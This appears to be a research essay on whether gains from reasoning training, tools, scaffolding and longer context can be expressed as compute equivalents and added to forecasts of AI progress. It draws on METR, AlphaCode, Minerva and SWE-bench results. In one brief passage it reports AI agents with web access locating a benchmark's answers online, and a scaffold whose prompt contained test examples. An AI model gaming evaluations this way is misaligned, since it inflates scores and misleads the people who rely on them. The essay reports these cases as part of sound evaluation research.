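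Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, ran this test on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many, solving some problems that the trained models never did. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ability.

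This fits the word "unhobbling" well, but there are good objections. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept its advantage. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

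The answer probably depends on the amount of training. A short run mostly makes a model use good methods it already has more often, as Yue and colleagues found. A long run can build on those methods, because once a skill is reliable, the next one is easier to find by trial and error. Most of the models in this dispute were small, and labs have since greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, so the results of early 2025 are weak evidence about what frontier training does now.

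The distinction between latent and new abilities is also less sharp than the argument suggests. Random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, and nobody would call that a latent ability. An ability that shows up once in 200 attempts is useful if a program can check the answers, as with code that has to pass a test. For a research plan or a legal argument, somebody would have to read all 200. In such cases, raising the success rate to one in two changes what the model can do in practice, whether the ability was latent or new.

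Whether reasoning training reveals existing abilities or creates new ones matters for forecasting how far the gains can go. If it only reveals what a base model could already do, each base model has a limit. Once training has made the model's rare successes routine, further improvement has to come from a better base model. Aschenbrenner seems to accept something like this when he writes that unhobblings are "likely finite". If the training creates new abilities, it has no such limit, and it would compete with pretraining for the same chips as a way to make models smarter.

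## Can tools, scaffolding and longer context be given a compute value?

Longer reasoning makes better use of what the model has already learned, so one can at least ask how much extra training would have had the same effect. Tools and scaffolding connect the model to things outside it, and for many tasks no amount of training would do the same. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that synthesises chemicals by searching the web, writing code and sending instructions to a liquid-handling robot. A language model without such tools can explain how to make ibuprofen but couldn't make it even if it were trained with a million times more compute.

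On such tasks the plain model scores zero at every level of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is undefined. Treating it as infinite would be useless in a count of OOMs, because the total would be infinite whatever the other terms were, and an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would get the same value as one that always succeeds.

Davidson and colleagues therefore give no estimate for most of the agents they review, such as Voyager, which plays Minecraft and saves the code for each skill it learns. For scaffolding, the 5–30x range that *From GPT-4 to AGI* takes from the survey is based on a single agent, tested mainly on short coding problems.

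To get around the obstacle, the survey suggests finding benchmarks that a plain model can also attempt, or comparing one agent with another. Comparing agents does yield a CEG, but it measures the value of improving a scaffold, not the value of adding one to a plain model.

### Tools and scaffolds that can be converted

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system or a calendar, and how to use the result. The model had 6.7 billion parameters, and learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. Davidson and colleagues compared it with larger models that had no tools:

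| Type of task | Larger model that Toolformer beat | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge, maths, questions about dates | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | More than 20x |
| Question answering | OPT, 66 billion parameters | More than 7x |
| Translation | None | About 1x |

The gain in maths arises because a calculator gets sums right with almost no compute, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic from text and still makes mistakes with long numbers. A researcher could make this CEG almost as large as they liked by testing longer numbers. But the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use the tools at all, so having a tool doesn't guarantee a gain.

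The CEG counts only the compute used to train Toolformer itself, not the compute used to train the models it calls for question answering and translation. Like Orca, Toolformer was also compared with models from a different family.

The survey's figure of about 13x for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with a web browser, measures only the gain from training it on more human demonstrations of browsing. Eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The model had the browser in every case, so the value of the browser itself remains unknown.

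LATS is the only scaffold with an estimate. It explores many possible solutions as branches of a tree. On coding problems, the model can run each attempt, use the result to identify what went wrong, and choose which branch to extend. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, which gives LATS a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 10x.

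LATS tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per option, so an answer can take 80 times as much compute as a direct one. That is 1.9 OOMs of test-time compute for a gain equivalent to more than 1 OOM of training compute. This ratio is within the range for longer reasoning and repeated attempts, so much of the benefit may come from the extra attempts and the chance to run the code. A fairer test of the tree search would give GPT-3.5 80 independent attempts and let it run the code from each.

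The survey has a second estimate for LATS, on HotpotQA, where a question requires combining facts from several documents. LATS scored 71 and ReAct, a simpler agent, scored 32. Plain GPT-4 beat plain GPT-3.5 by 15 points, so if 10x compute buys 15 points, the 39-point gap is worth

$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

Davidson and colleagues call this very uncertain because the line has only two data points. The calculation also mixes two kinds of comparison, since the 39-point difference is between two agents while the slope comes from models without a scaffold.

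### Devin on SWE-bench

The essay compares a score of 2% for GPT-4 alone with 14–23% for GPT-4 with Devin's scaffolding. The *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) from Cognition, Devin's maker, says Devin fixed 79 of 570 software issues, or 13.86%. The best earlier result without help was 1.96%, but it came from Anthropic's Claude 2, not GPT-4. Cognition doesn't name the models inside Devin, so the two scores may differ because of the model as well as the scaffold.

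The 23% comes from a separate experiment on 100 tasks, in which Cognition also gave Devin the unit tests that would decide whether its fix was correct. Cognition calls this result "incomparable" with others on SWE-bench. For one issue, the fix had to produce an error message with exact wording that Devin could hardly have guessed without seeing the test. The rise from 14% to 23% therefore comes from giving Devin more information, with the scaffold unchanged.

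Even the 2% and 14% scores come from setups that differ in several ways. A separate retrieval system chose files for Claude 2, which then had to write its fix without running anything. Devin could look through the whole repository, run tests and revise its work for up to 45 minutes. Finding the right files matters a lot on its own, since Claude 2's score rose to 4.80% when it was told which files to edit.

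A scaffold can still produce most of this improvement. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold from Princeton, solved 12.29% of the tasks with GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI*. It is hard to work out how much of Devin's improvement came from its scaffold. In Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, replacing GPT-4o with o1 in parts of a simplified Devin raised its score significantly on the company's own tests.

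If scaffolding raised the success rate from 2% to 14%, it increased the odds of success about eightfold. That gain would be worth about 30x more training compute if each OOM multiplied a plain model's odds by four, and 1,000x if each OOM only doubled them. The plain models in Cognition's comparison all scored below 5%, so they provide very little evidence about which rate is right.

### METR's versions of GPT-4

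Aschenbrenner attributes GPT-4's later rise from 20% to nearly 40% on METR's agent tasks to better post-training, tools and scaffolding together. METR (2024) separated their effects, and scaffolding accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

METR first put successive versions of GPT-4 into the same basic scaffold, which could run commands and Python code. The base model also got a demonstration in its prompt, since it couldn't be expected to behave like an agent without one. The score rose from 5% for the base model to 30% for OpenAI's June 2023 version. METR then kept that version and added tools for browsing and editing files, better prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

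Two scaffolds that were popular at the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

METR also gives a comparison that is close to a CEG. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as switching METR's most elaborate agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. If that switch represents 10x more training compute, which is the survey's guess, post-training was worth about 10x. At the same rate, METR's own 8-point gain was worth about 2x.

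Neither number is very reliable. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for either model, and GPT-4 probably had better algorithms and data too. More importantly, both models were tuned and tested with full scaffolding, so comparing them doesn't show how a base model's score rises with compute. METR tested only one base model, and estimating that relationship would take at least two.

The scores could be off in either direction. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it included some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at some of them. Both choices probably made the improvement look bigger. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and didn't try some obvious techniques, so a better scaffold might have gained more than 8 points.

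### Longer context

Unlike scaffolding, which gives a model more steps, longer context gives it more to read. *From GPT-4 to AGI* supports its claim that longer context is a gain in compute efficiency with one graph from Google, which shows how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash predict text as the amount of preceding text grows. In principle, one could look for the point where Flash with a long context predicts as well as Pro with a short one, and divide Pro's training compute by Flash's. But the essay describes Flash only as "presumably smaller", so the graph supports the claim but doesn't give a multiple.

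The closest measured case in the survey is retrieval, where software finds passages similar to the text so far and supplies them to the model. Adding a retrieval mechanism called RETRO to already trained language models took less than 3.3% of their original training compute. On C4, a collection of web text, a model with 425 million parameters and RETRO predicted text better than a model with 7.5 billion parameters without it, a CEG of 17x. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the CEG was 43x, perhaps because a large database is likely to contain very similar text. Two other datasets showed almost no gain. The gain therefore ranged from about 0 to 1.6 OOMs, depending on whether the database contained useful text.

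The usefulness of the text in a model's context matters more than its length. A few solved examples fit easily into GPT-3's short context. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they helped a small GPT-3 model beat one trained with 26 times the compute, but on a set of questions about conversations they helped only about as much as doubling the training compute. Extra text can also make results worse. Cognition found that o1 was more sensitive than earlier models to unnecessary text in its context.

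The essay's most impressive example of longer context has no compute equivalent. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar and a dictionary in its prompt. Kalamang hardly appears on the internet, so training a bigger model on more web text wouldn't have taught it the language. More public text also wouldn't give a model the background that a new employee picks up, because it doesn't include a company's private messages. Longer context helps a great deal in such cases, but calling it a compute efficiency gain suggests that a lab could have achieved the same result with more chips.

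### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent experiments hold the model fixed and change only the scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in more than 21,000 runs. On two benchmarks, they compared scaffolds built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce results from scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper.

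The best scaffold also depends on the model. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

The largest difference appeared a few weeks later. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the leaderboard's team compares the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

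| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 points |

(Corrections to the grading later raised the 78% to 95%, but the team reports no corrected score for CORE-Agent.)

Unlike the gain from LATS, this one didn't require more spending. The Opus 4.5 run cost $87 with Claude Code, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, and $169 with CORE-Agent, according to its page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The gain for Opus 4.5 amounts to sixteen tasks. The benchmark has only 45, so Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could be partly luck.

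One still can't convert the 36 points into compute. Among these four models, Opus 4.1 comes first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. A researcher would have to choose one scaffold as the baseline before drawing a curve, and that choice would determine which models look more capable. Also, no model had scored above 51% with CORE-Agent, so the curve would have to extend far beyond the data to reach 78%.

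Tests on METR's tasks gave a very different result for the same model and the same scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with METR's simpler scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR randomly resampled the data many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat aAplain loop of acting and looking at the result in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

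The baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. CORE-Agent contains detailed instructions written for earlier models, and the leaderboard's team suspects that these instructions hold back more capable models. METR's plain loop has few instructions. If the team is right, part of the 36-point gain came from removing a bad scaffold, and a CEG based on the gain would wrongly attribute that part to Claude Code. METR's tasks also run without a human user, whereas people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

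How much the scaffold matters varies widely between benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimates ran from 0.15 on web browsing to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error. The reversal in the table above therefore happened on the benchmark where scaffolds agree most. (They can agree on a long list of strong and weak models and still disagree about four similar ones.)

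Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. An agent might solve ten new tasks but fail ten it used to solve. Its CEG would then be 1x, which would mislead a user who cares about the ten new tasks.

Agents can also score higher because they have access to a benchmark's answers or test examples. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents with web access located a benchmark's answers online. They also discarded a scaffold for customer-service tasks because its prompt contained examples from the test.

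### Have newer models absorbed the scaffold?

A model with reasoning training now does much of its planning and self-criticism in its own chain of thought, so elaborate scaffolds should add less than they did in 2023. METR's result for Opus 4.5 fits this well. So do the figures in a comment on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, which give Claude 4 Opus 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with what is presumably a fuller scaffold. A command line and a simple loop are now enough for the model to reach most of its score.

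But the scaffold still matters. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks, OpenAI's Astra scores 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to a Snorkel AI leaderboard. The Codex score is double the ChatGPT score, but the difference is only eight tasks, and the two products may differ in their tools and settings as well as in how they organise the work.

Developers may also be training models to work with a particular scaffold, which is another way of moving the scaffold's benefit into the model. The leaderboard's team offers this as a possible reason why Anthropic's newer models gained so much from Claude Code. METR similarly thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. When a model is trained this way, the gain comes partly from post-training and partly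 from the scaffold, and testing the same model in a different scaffold can't separate the two.

A model can learn to plan and criticize its own work because both consist of writing text, but training can't give it access to a computer. Opus 4.5 did as well on METR's tasks with a plain loop as with Claude Code, though both let it run commands and see the results. Without that access, it could have described solutions to many of the tasks but completed few of them, however much compute Anthropic had used to train it.

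## Can the gains be added to one another and to the compute trend?

Adding techniques' compute equivalents in OOMs means multiplying their factors, so the total is right only under four conditions. A technique worth 10x by itself must still be worth 10x when combined with the others. It must be worth as much on the future model as on the model that researchers tested. It must help with the same tasks as everything else in the sum, and no other part of the sum may already include it. Money and chips meet all four conditions almost by definition. Unhobbling doesn't reliably meet any of them, although some of the resulting errors make the total too high and others make it too low.

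### Do combined techniques multiply?

Few researchers report what happens as they add one technique after another. DeepMind did so for AlphaCode, its 2022 system for competitive programming. The model writes 1,000 candidate programs for each problem, a filter removes those that fail the example tests, and the system submits up to ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues collected the results for a version with about a billion parameters:

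| Technique added | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| Extra training task: filling in hidden words | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering (adjusting the model's confidence in training) | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Telling the model each problem's topic and difficulty | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Labelling training solutions as right or wrong | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD (focusing training on the likeliest solutions) | 12.4% | +1.8 |
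| Grouping similar programs before choosing ten | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Three of the six steps lowered the score. The smallest drops are probably noise, but those steps clearly didn't add much. The gains from the other three steps total 6.7 points, while the full set gained only 5.5. Adding up gains from separate papers, which mostly report successes, would give the larger number. The order matters too, because each change in the table shows what a technique adds to the ones above it. Telling the model a problem's topic might have helped if it had come first.

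With all six techniques, a version with 300 million parameters solved 7.5% of the problems. That narrowly beat the plain billion-parameter model, which took about six times as much compute to train. The six techniques together therefore have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of at least 6x, or 0.8 OOM. If each had been worth 5x, the low end of the survey's typical range, and the gains had multiplied, the total would have been about 16,000x, or 4.2 OOMs. (This comparison is a little harsh, because AlphaCode was already an elaborate system before DeepMind added any of the six.)

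AlphaCode also offers a case where multiplying is nearly legitimate. With the six techniques in place, DeepMind raised the number of candidate programs from 1,000 to a million. The 300-million-parameter model then beat a 9-billion-parameter model that had about 100 times its training compute but still wrote 1,000 candidates. DeepMind measured this gain on top of the others, so we don't have to assume it is independent of them. Multiplying 6x by 100x to get 600x requires only that the six techniques help the larger model as much as the smaller one.

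For Minerva, multiplying gives a much less believable answer. Davidson and colleagues used their straight-line method to convert its gain from fine-tuning alone, and from fine-tuning combined with voting among many answers:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Implied factor for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700x | 1,200,000x | About 700x |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67x | 2,400x | 36x |
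| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) | 5x | 12x | 2.4x |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 5x | 6x | 1.2x |

A gain of 1,200,000x is 6.1 OOMs, slightly more than Aschenbrenner's highest estimate for all the growth in base effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that gain applied to the largest PaLM model, which took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a plain model would need $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP to match Minerva on MATH. GPT-4 got a similar score with at most $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is at least 75,000 times less. GPT-4 had better methods than PaLM, but surely not by enough to explain that difference.

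The factor for voting is also suspicious. Minerva voted among 64 answers on MATH, which is 1.8 OOMs of test-time compute. At the rule-of-thumb rate of 1 to 2 OOMs of test-time compute per OOM of training compute, voting should replace 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs of training compute, but the straight line gives 2.8. The error probably comes more from the line than from combining the gains, because the two gains together raised the score far beyond anything the plain models had reached. In their summary table, Davidson and colleagues give only a lower bound of 2,000x for the two harder benchmarks.

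They suspect that returns diminish when several techniques are used on the same task, so that the combined gain is much lower than the product of the individual gains. They couldn't test this because few papers report results for techniques both separately and together.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a more direct test for changes to the main training run. The researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured the loss of efficiency. Multiplying the results for four components predicts that the modern design should be 3.55x (0.55 OOM) as efficient as one with all four older parts. The measured gain was 1.33x (0.12 OOM). The full change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9x gain, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7x.

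The paper suggests that this happens because parts of a design suit each other. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much the new engine contributed to progress. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7x for the four components, much closer to the predicted 3.55x. Aschenbrenner cites a 6x gain for a similar package of changes, also at small scale. Such a package is therefore worth between 0.1 and 0.8 OOM, depending on the experiment.

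Techniques can also make each other more effective. Long chains of thought helped little before reasoning training taught models to stay on the subject. A scaffold does little for a base model that ignores instructions, and a chat-tuned model can't fix software without a way to run code. In such cases, multiplying the gains measured separately would underestimate the total.

### What happens when a gain depends on scale?

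One can add a constant efficiency gain to any amount of extra compute, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A later revision of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that this advantage grew from 7.9x to 29x within its experiments, slightly above the original figures.

The fitted curves show what this does to the sum. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to $C^{-a}$ for the old design and $C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is training compute. The compute $C'$ that the old design would need to match the new one is then

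$$\log_{10} C' = \text{constant} + \frac{b}{a}\,\log_{10} C$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the constant is the efficiency gain in OOMs and can be added to the compute. But the revised fits give 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, a ratio of about 1.4. Each additional OOM of compute for a Transformer therefore has the same effect as about 1.4 additional OOMs for an LSTM.

Suppose a lab switches to Transformers when their advantage over LSTMs is 10x, and then increases its compute by 3 OOMs. A simple sum gives 3 + 1 = 4 OOMs. But the advantage grows to about 150x with the added compute, so the true total, measured in LSTM compute, is about 5.2 OOMs. The extra 1.2 OOMs depend on both the larger computers and the Transformer, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

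Aschenbrenner's own examples have this problem. He values the Transformer at very roughly 10x. Ho and colleagues estimated about 7x, but warned that this might be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates by extrapolation that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a gain of 846x at the compute frontier of 2025.

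The gain from the Chinchilla rule is even more awkward to add because it depends on scale. Aschenbrenner credits the rule with 3x at about the scale of GPT-3, and more at larger scales. By the paper's formula, the gain was nearly 10x at about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly below GPT-3's training compute. But it was almost nothing around $10^{20}$ FLOP, where the new rule and the older one it replaced gave similar results, so a lab that tested the rule only at that scale would have missed one of the most valuable improvements of the period.

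The paper puts the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x for models that kept up with the growing compute frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the gain would have been only 155x for someone who stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. In OOMs, the total falls from 4.3 to 2.2, so about half of the measured algorithmic progress depended on the growth in compute.

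This matters for a forecast that starts from GPT-4, which was already a Transformer. If a lab trains the same kind of Transformer with 3 OOMs more compute, it gains 3 OOMs over GPT-4. Measured against an LSTM, the gain is 4.2 OOMs, and the extra 1.2 OOMs would look like algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hadn't changed. If the historical efficiency trend contains much of such progress, adding the trend to future compute growth counts part of that growth twice.

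How much it contains is hard to say, because the estimates for 2025 extend the LSTM curve about six OOMs beyond the experiments. Epoch AI doubts that the slopes can be trusted that far. It also notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale would.

Nobody has measured comparable curves for unhobbling. Forethought expects reasoning training to work better at larger scales, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward and a weak model may never produce any. Epoch AI also thinks that chat tuning and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2. But gains can also shrink. Telling a model to think step by step became less useful as models improved, and Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce, but using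 all the data is best when there is enough compute. So a forecaster who adds a 10x gain measured on a GPT-4-level model to 5 more OOMs of base effective compute doesn't know whether the sum is too high or too low.

### One total or many?

If a technique helps with only some tasks, effective compute needs a separate total for each task rather than a single number. Suppose a lab gains 2 OOMs from compute and algorithms, and longer reasoning adds 1 OOM on maths but nothing on translation. The total is then 3 OOMs for maths and 2 for translation.

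Ignoring the difference produces absurd totals. Multiplying the survey's summary figures for twelve techniques, leaving out InstructGPT and Minerva's voting because their gains are so extreme, gives more than 13 OOMs. That is over twice Aschenbrenner's highest estimate for base effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But the figures are for different tasks, including predicting the text of Wikipedia articles, grade-school maths and programming puzzles, and no task benefits from all of the techniques.

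Several narrow techniques may still be valuable together, because they can improve a wider range of tasks even if no single task improves enormously. An AI researcher needs to read papers, write code and run experiments, so a model with moderate gains on all three may be more useful than one with a huge gain on maths. Adding OOMs can't represent this kind of improvement, since it treats moderate gains on several tasks as if they were one large gain on a single task.

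### Counting the same gain twice

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner cites the falling price of reaching a given score on the MATH benchmark as evidence for algorithmic efficiency, and GPT-4's rising score on it as evidence for unhobbling. Post-training that raises a model's score also makes any given score cheaper to reach, because a smaller model can then reach it. The same improvement can therefore be counted as both unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency.

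The 20x fall in price from Minerva to GPT-4 shows how the categories of gains overlap. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, voting had raised Minerva's cost by about the same factor. GPT-4 reached a similar score by answering once. Davidson and colleagues had already counted the voting as an enhancement because it raised Minerva's score. The later saving only offset the added cost of voting, so a sum that includes the higher score and the lower price but leaves out that added cost counts one improvement twice.

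Some of the saving also counts as growth in training compute. By the estimates Aschenbrenner uses, GPT-4 had 3 to 16 times as much training compute as the largest PaLM model, which presumably helped it manage without the voting.

Distillation creates a similar overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the improvement in the cost of running models. Epoch AI notes that estimates of a small model's training compute usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model it learned from, so the small model looks more efficient than it was. The larger model's training run also appears under physical compute.

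The overlap now appears in compute budgets as well as in the evidence, because reasoning training itself uses compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about as good as o1, took $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though both had first learned from examples that other reasoning models wrote. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for it, a figure that almost certainly refers to reasoning training.

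While reinforcement learning uses little compute relative to pretraining, even very fast growth in it hardly affects total training compute. If a lab increases reinforcement learning compute from 0.002% of pretraining compute to 20%, that stage grows by 4 OOMs, but the total grows by only 20%, or 0.08 OOM. Adding the 4 OOMs to the compute trend would therefore be a mistake.

However, reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months, and Epoch AI expected it to catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year, then grow only as fast as total training compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning.

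Suppose a lab keeps its base model and spends nine times the original training compute on reasoning training, which raises its total training compute tenfold, or 1 OOM. Suppose the new model also performs as well as a model trained with ten times the original compute but no reasoning training, so the CEG is 10x. Counting 1 OOM for compute and 1 OOM for unhobbling would give 2 OOMs, but effective compute has grown by only 1, so the lab can count either the compute it spent on reasoning training or the resulting gain, but not both.

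In practice, labs increase pretraining too, so the overlap is usually partial. Here is an invented example with all three columns, for performance on maths:

| Driver | Naive count | Without the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 100x (2 OOMs) | 50x (1.7 OOMs) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10x (1 OOM) | 3.3x (0.5 OOM) |
| Unhobbling | 10x (1 OOM) | 10x (1 OOM) |
| **Total** | **10,000x (4 OOMs)** | **About 1,700x (3.2 OOMs)** |

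The lab has 100 times as much training compute as before, but spends half of it on reasoning training, so pretraining compute has grown only 50x. The lab estimated its 10x efficiency gain from the falling price of reaching a given maths score, but post-training accounts for a factor of 3 in that fall and is already counted in the unhobbling row. Together, these overlaps make the naive total six times too high, even though each entry in the column correctly measures something. For a task that unhobbling doesn't help, the corrected total would be only about 170x, or 2.2 OOMs.

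### Is rough addition good enough?

Aschenbrenner has a reasonable defence. He writes that "the error bars are large", and his range for growth in base effective compute from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 is 3 to 6 OOMs. An error of 0.8 OOM, as in the example above, is much smaller than the width of that range. At the essay's trend rate of about 1 OOM a year, it would move the forecast by roughly ten months. His total of 5 OOMs also leaves out unhobbling, so an overlap between unhobbling and compute can't inflate it unless that overlap is already included in the figures for the other two drivers.

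He adds the two low estimates together and the two high ones together, which also makes his range wider than if he had treated the drivers as independent. Independent drivers would be unlikely to both come out at the same extreme. But if efficiency gains depend on compute, both could easily fall short, and adding the extremes is sensible.

The defence works less well for anyone who adds a third column. Wide error bars are a good answer to errors that may go either way, such as a scaling slope that is a little too steep or too shallow. But double counting always makes the total too high, and the excess can grow with every technique on the list. Interactions between techniques are less predictable, but where several serve the same task, as in AlphaCode, multiplying typical gains can be off by several OOMs, which a range of 3 OOMs doesn't cover.

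Rough addition is also a poor guide to what happens if one driver stops, because it leaves the other gains unchanged. If chip supplies stalled, efficiency gains that depend on larger training runs would slow down too, and labs would have less room to expand reasoning training.

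## Do these gains arrive at a steady yearly rate?

Forecasting effective compute in 2027 requires knowing how often unhobbling gains occur as well as how large they are. Suppose a technique worth 10x (1 OOM) arrives in 2024 and nothing comparable follows. The total gain since 2023 is then 10x in both 2025 and 2027. A trend of 0.5 OOM a year, which requires a further gain of about 3x every year, also gives 10x by 2025 but reaches 100x by 2027. An analyst who compares only 2023 with 2025 therefore can't tell the single gain from the trend.

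Aschenbrenner's remark that unhobblings are "likely finite" suggests he thought of them as separate steps. He gives yearly rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency, but for unhobbling he only lists the changes he expects by 2027. Steps can still add up to a fairly steady trend if researchers keep finding new ones. Pretraining has also had big steps, such as the Transformer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability, including METR's time horizon and a combined maths index. It found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times faster than before. Reasoning training may have caused both changes, but several things changed at about the same time, so one can't credit the whole acceleration to reasoning training or convert it into a yearly compute-equivalent gain.

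### Which techniques still have room to improve?

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to offer no further gains. A developer could add the instruction only once, and current models reason without it. The basic gain from turning a base model into a chatbot has also already been made. Developers have to repeat chat tuning for every new base model, but this only preserves the old gain. The same goes for giving a model a calculator or a web browser.

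Refinements to the loss function, which defines what post-training tries to minimise, also seem to offer little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) describes about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The runs covered eight algorithms and 20 variants of DPO, a popular method of training on preferences. Changing the loss function moved scores by about 1 percentage point, switching to a different kind of training by about 10, and changing the size of the model by about 50. But the ranking of the algorithms changed with scale, so a method that looks mediocre on small models could still be useful on frontier models.

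Reasoning training is still developing, as RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* shows for DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, used fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning. R1, released a month later, used several stages of reinforcement learning. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialist models and distilled them into one, and for V4, in April 2026, it used more than ten specialists. DeepSeek evidently expected each change to help, but a list of recipes doesn't show whether the gains are getting larger or smaller.

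Part of the progress in reasoning also came from using more compute for post-training. Post-training was only a small part of training compute when OpenAI scaled it up for GPT-5, according to a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter post on that model. A lab can raise post-training from a small share of its training compute to half only once.

Scaffolding is harder to classify. Developers keep rewriting scaffolds, but some of that work only adapts them to new models, as when CORE-Agent's old instructions seemed to hold back Opus 4.5. Steven Byrnes describes something similar for training software in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. As chip clusters grow, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips from sitting idle more of the time. The possible gains are also limited, because no chip can run above its peak speed. A steady stream of improvements therefore doesn't guarantee a steady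 rise in performance.

### Two attempts at a rate for post-training

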